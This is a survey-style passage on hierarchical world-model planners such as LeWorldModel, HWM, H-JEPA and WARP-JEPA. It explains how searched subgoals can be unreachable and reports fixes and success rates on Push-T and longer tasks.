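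*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a subgoal that can't be executed "a model-induced fiction". In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) show how a planner produces one. They added an HWM-style upper level to LeWorldModel, and success on Push-T with goals 50 steps away fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. When they replaced the proposed subgoals with real future states from the recordings, success rose to 73.3%, which shows that the lower level could follow good subgoals.

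The search over macro-actions was at fault. CEM found vectors that no recorded movement would have produced, yet the high-level model predicted that they would reach the goal almost perfectly. The squared error of the first subgoal was about four times as large as for recorded macro-actions, but the cost didn't penalise this because it measured only the end of the plan. Keeping the search close to recorded macro-actions raised success to 48.7%, and following the whole list of subgoals without replanning raised it to 64.0%. With goals 75 steps away, replanning worked better, at 32.7% against 22.0%.

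HWM and H-JEPA use a looser safeguard, keeping each number in a macro-action between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its training values. This still allows combinations that never occurred in training. For example, if two of the numbers always rose and fell together, the planner can pick a high value for one and a low value for the other.

Such errors can affect more levels in a deeper hierarchy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, note that a bad solution near the top of H-JEPA misdirects every level beneath it. They also found that the search took up to 97.7% of the running time, so they replaced most of the search with networks trained both to reach low predicted costs and to imitate recorded behaviour. On Push-T, the original search found plans with a much lower predicted cost than the networks did (16.9 against 73.7) but succeeded less often (42.0% against 48.0%). Across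 the longer tasks, the networks made episodes 9.6 to 18.8 times faster.

Another approach is to learn subgoals from states that recorded trajectories passed through. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) trains a small network to steer HWM's high-level model towards such states and leaves the rest of HWM unchanged. This beat HWM's own search by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of H-JEPA's four tasks and matched it on the other. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) instead limits the number of environment steps between consecutive subgoals.

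Subgoals can be too vague to guide the end of a task, even when the robot reaches them, because an abstract latent state may not distinguish a block in place from one slightly out of place. Zhao and colleagues, who also give each level its own latent space, therefore drop the subgoals after a fixed number of rounds and plan directly towards the goal at the lower level. On five tasks with goals 100 steps away, their system averaged 69.5% success, compared with 38.6% for LeWorldModel, but it reached only 41.3% on Push-T.
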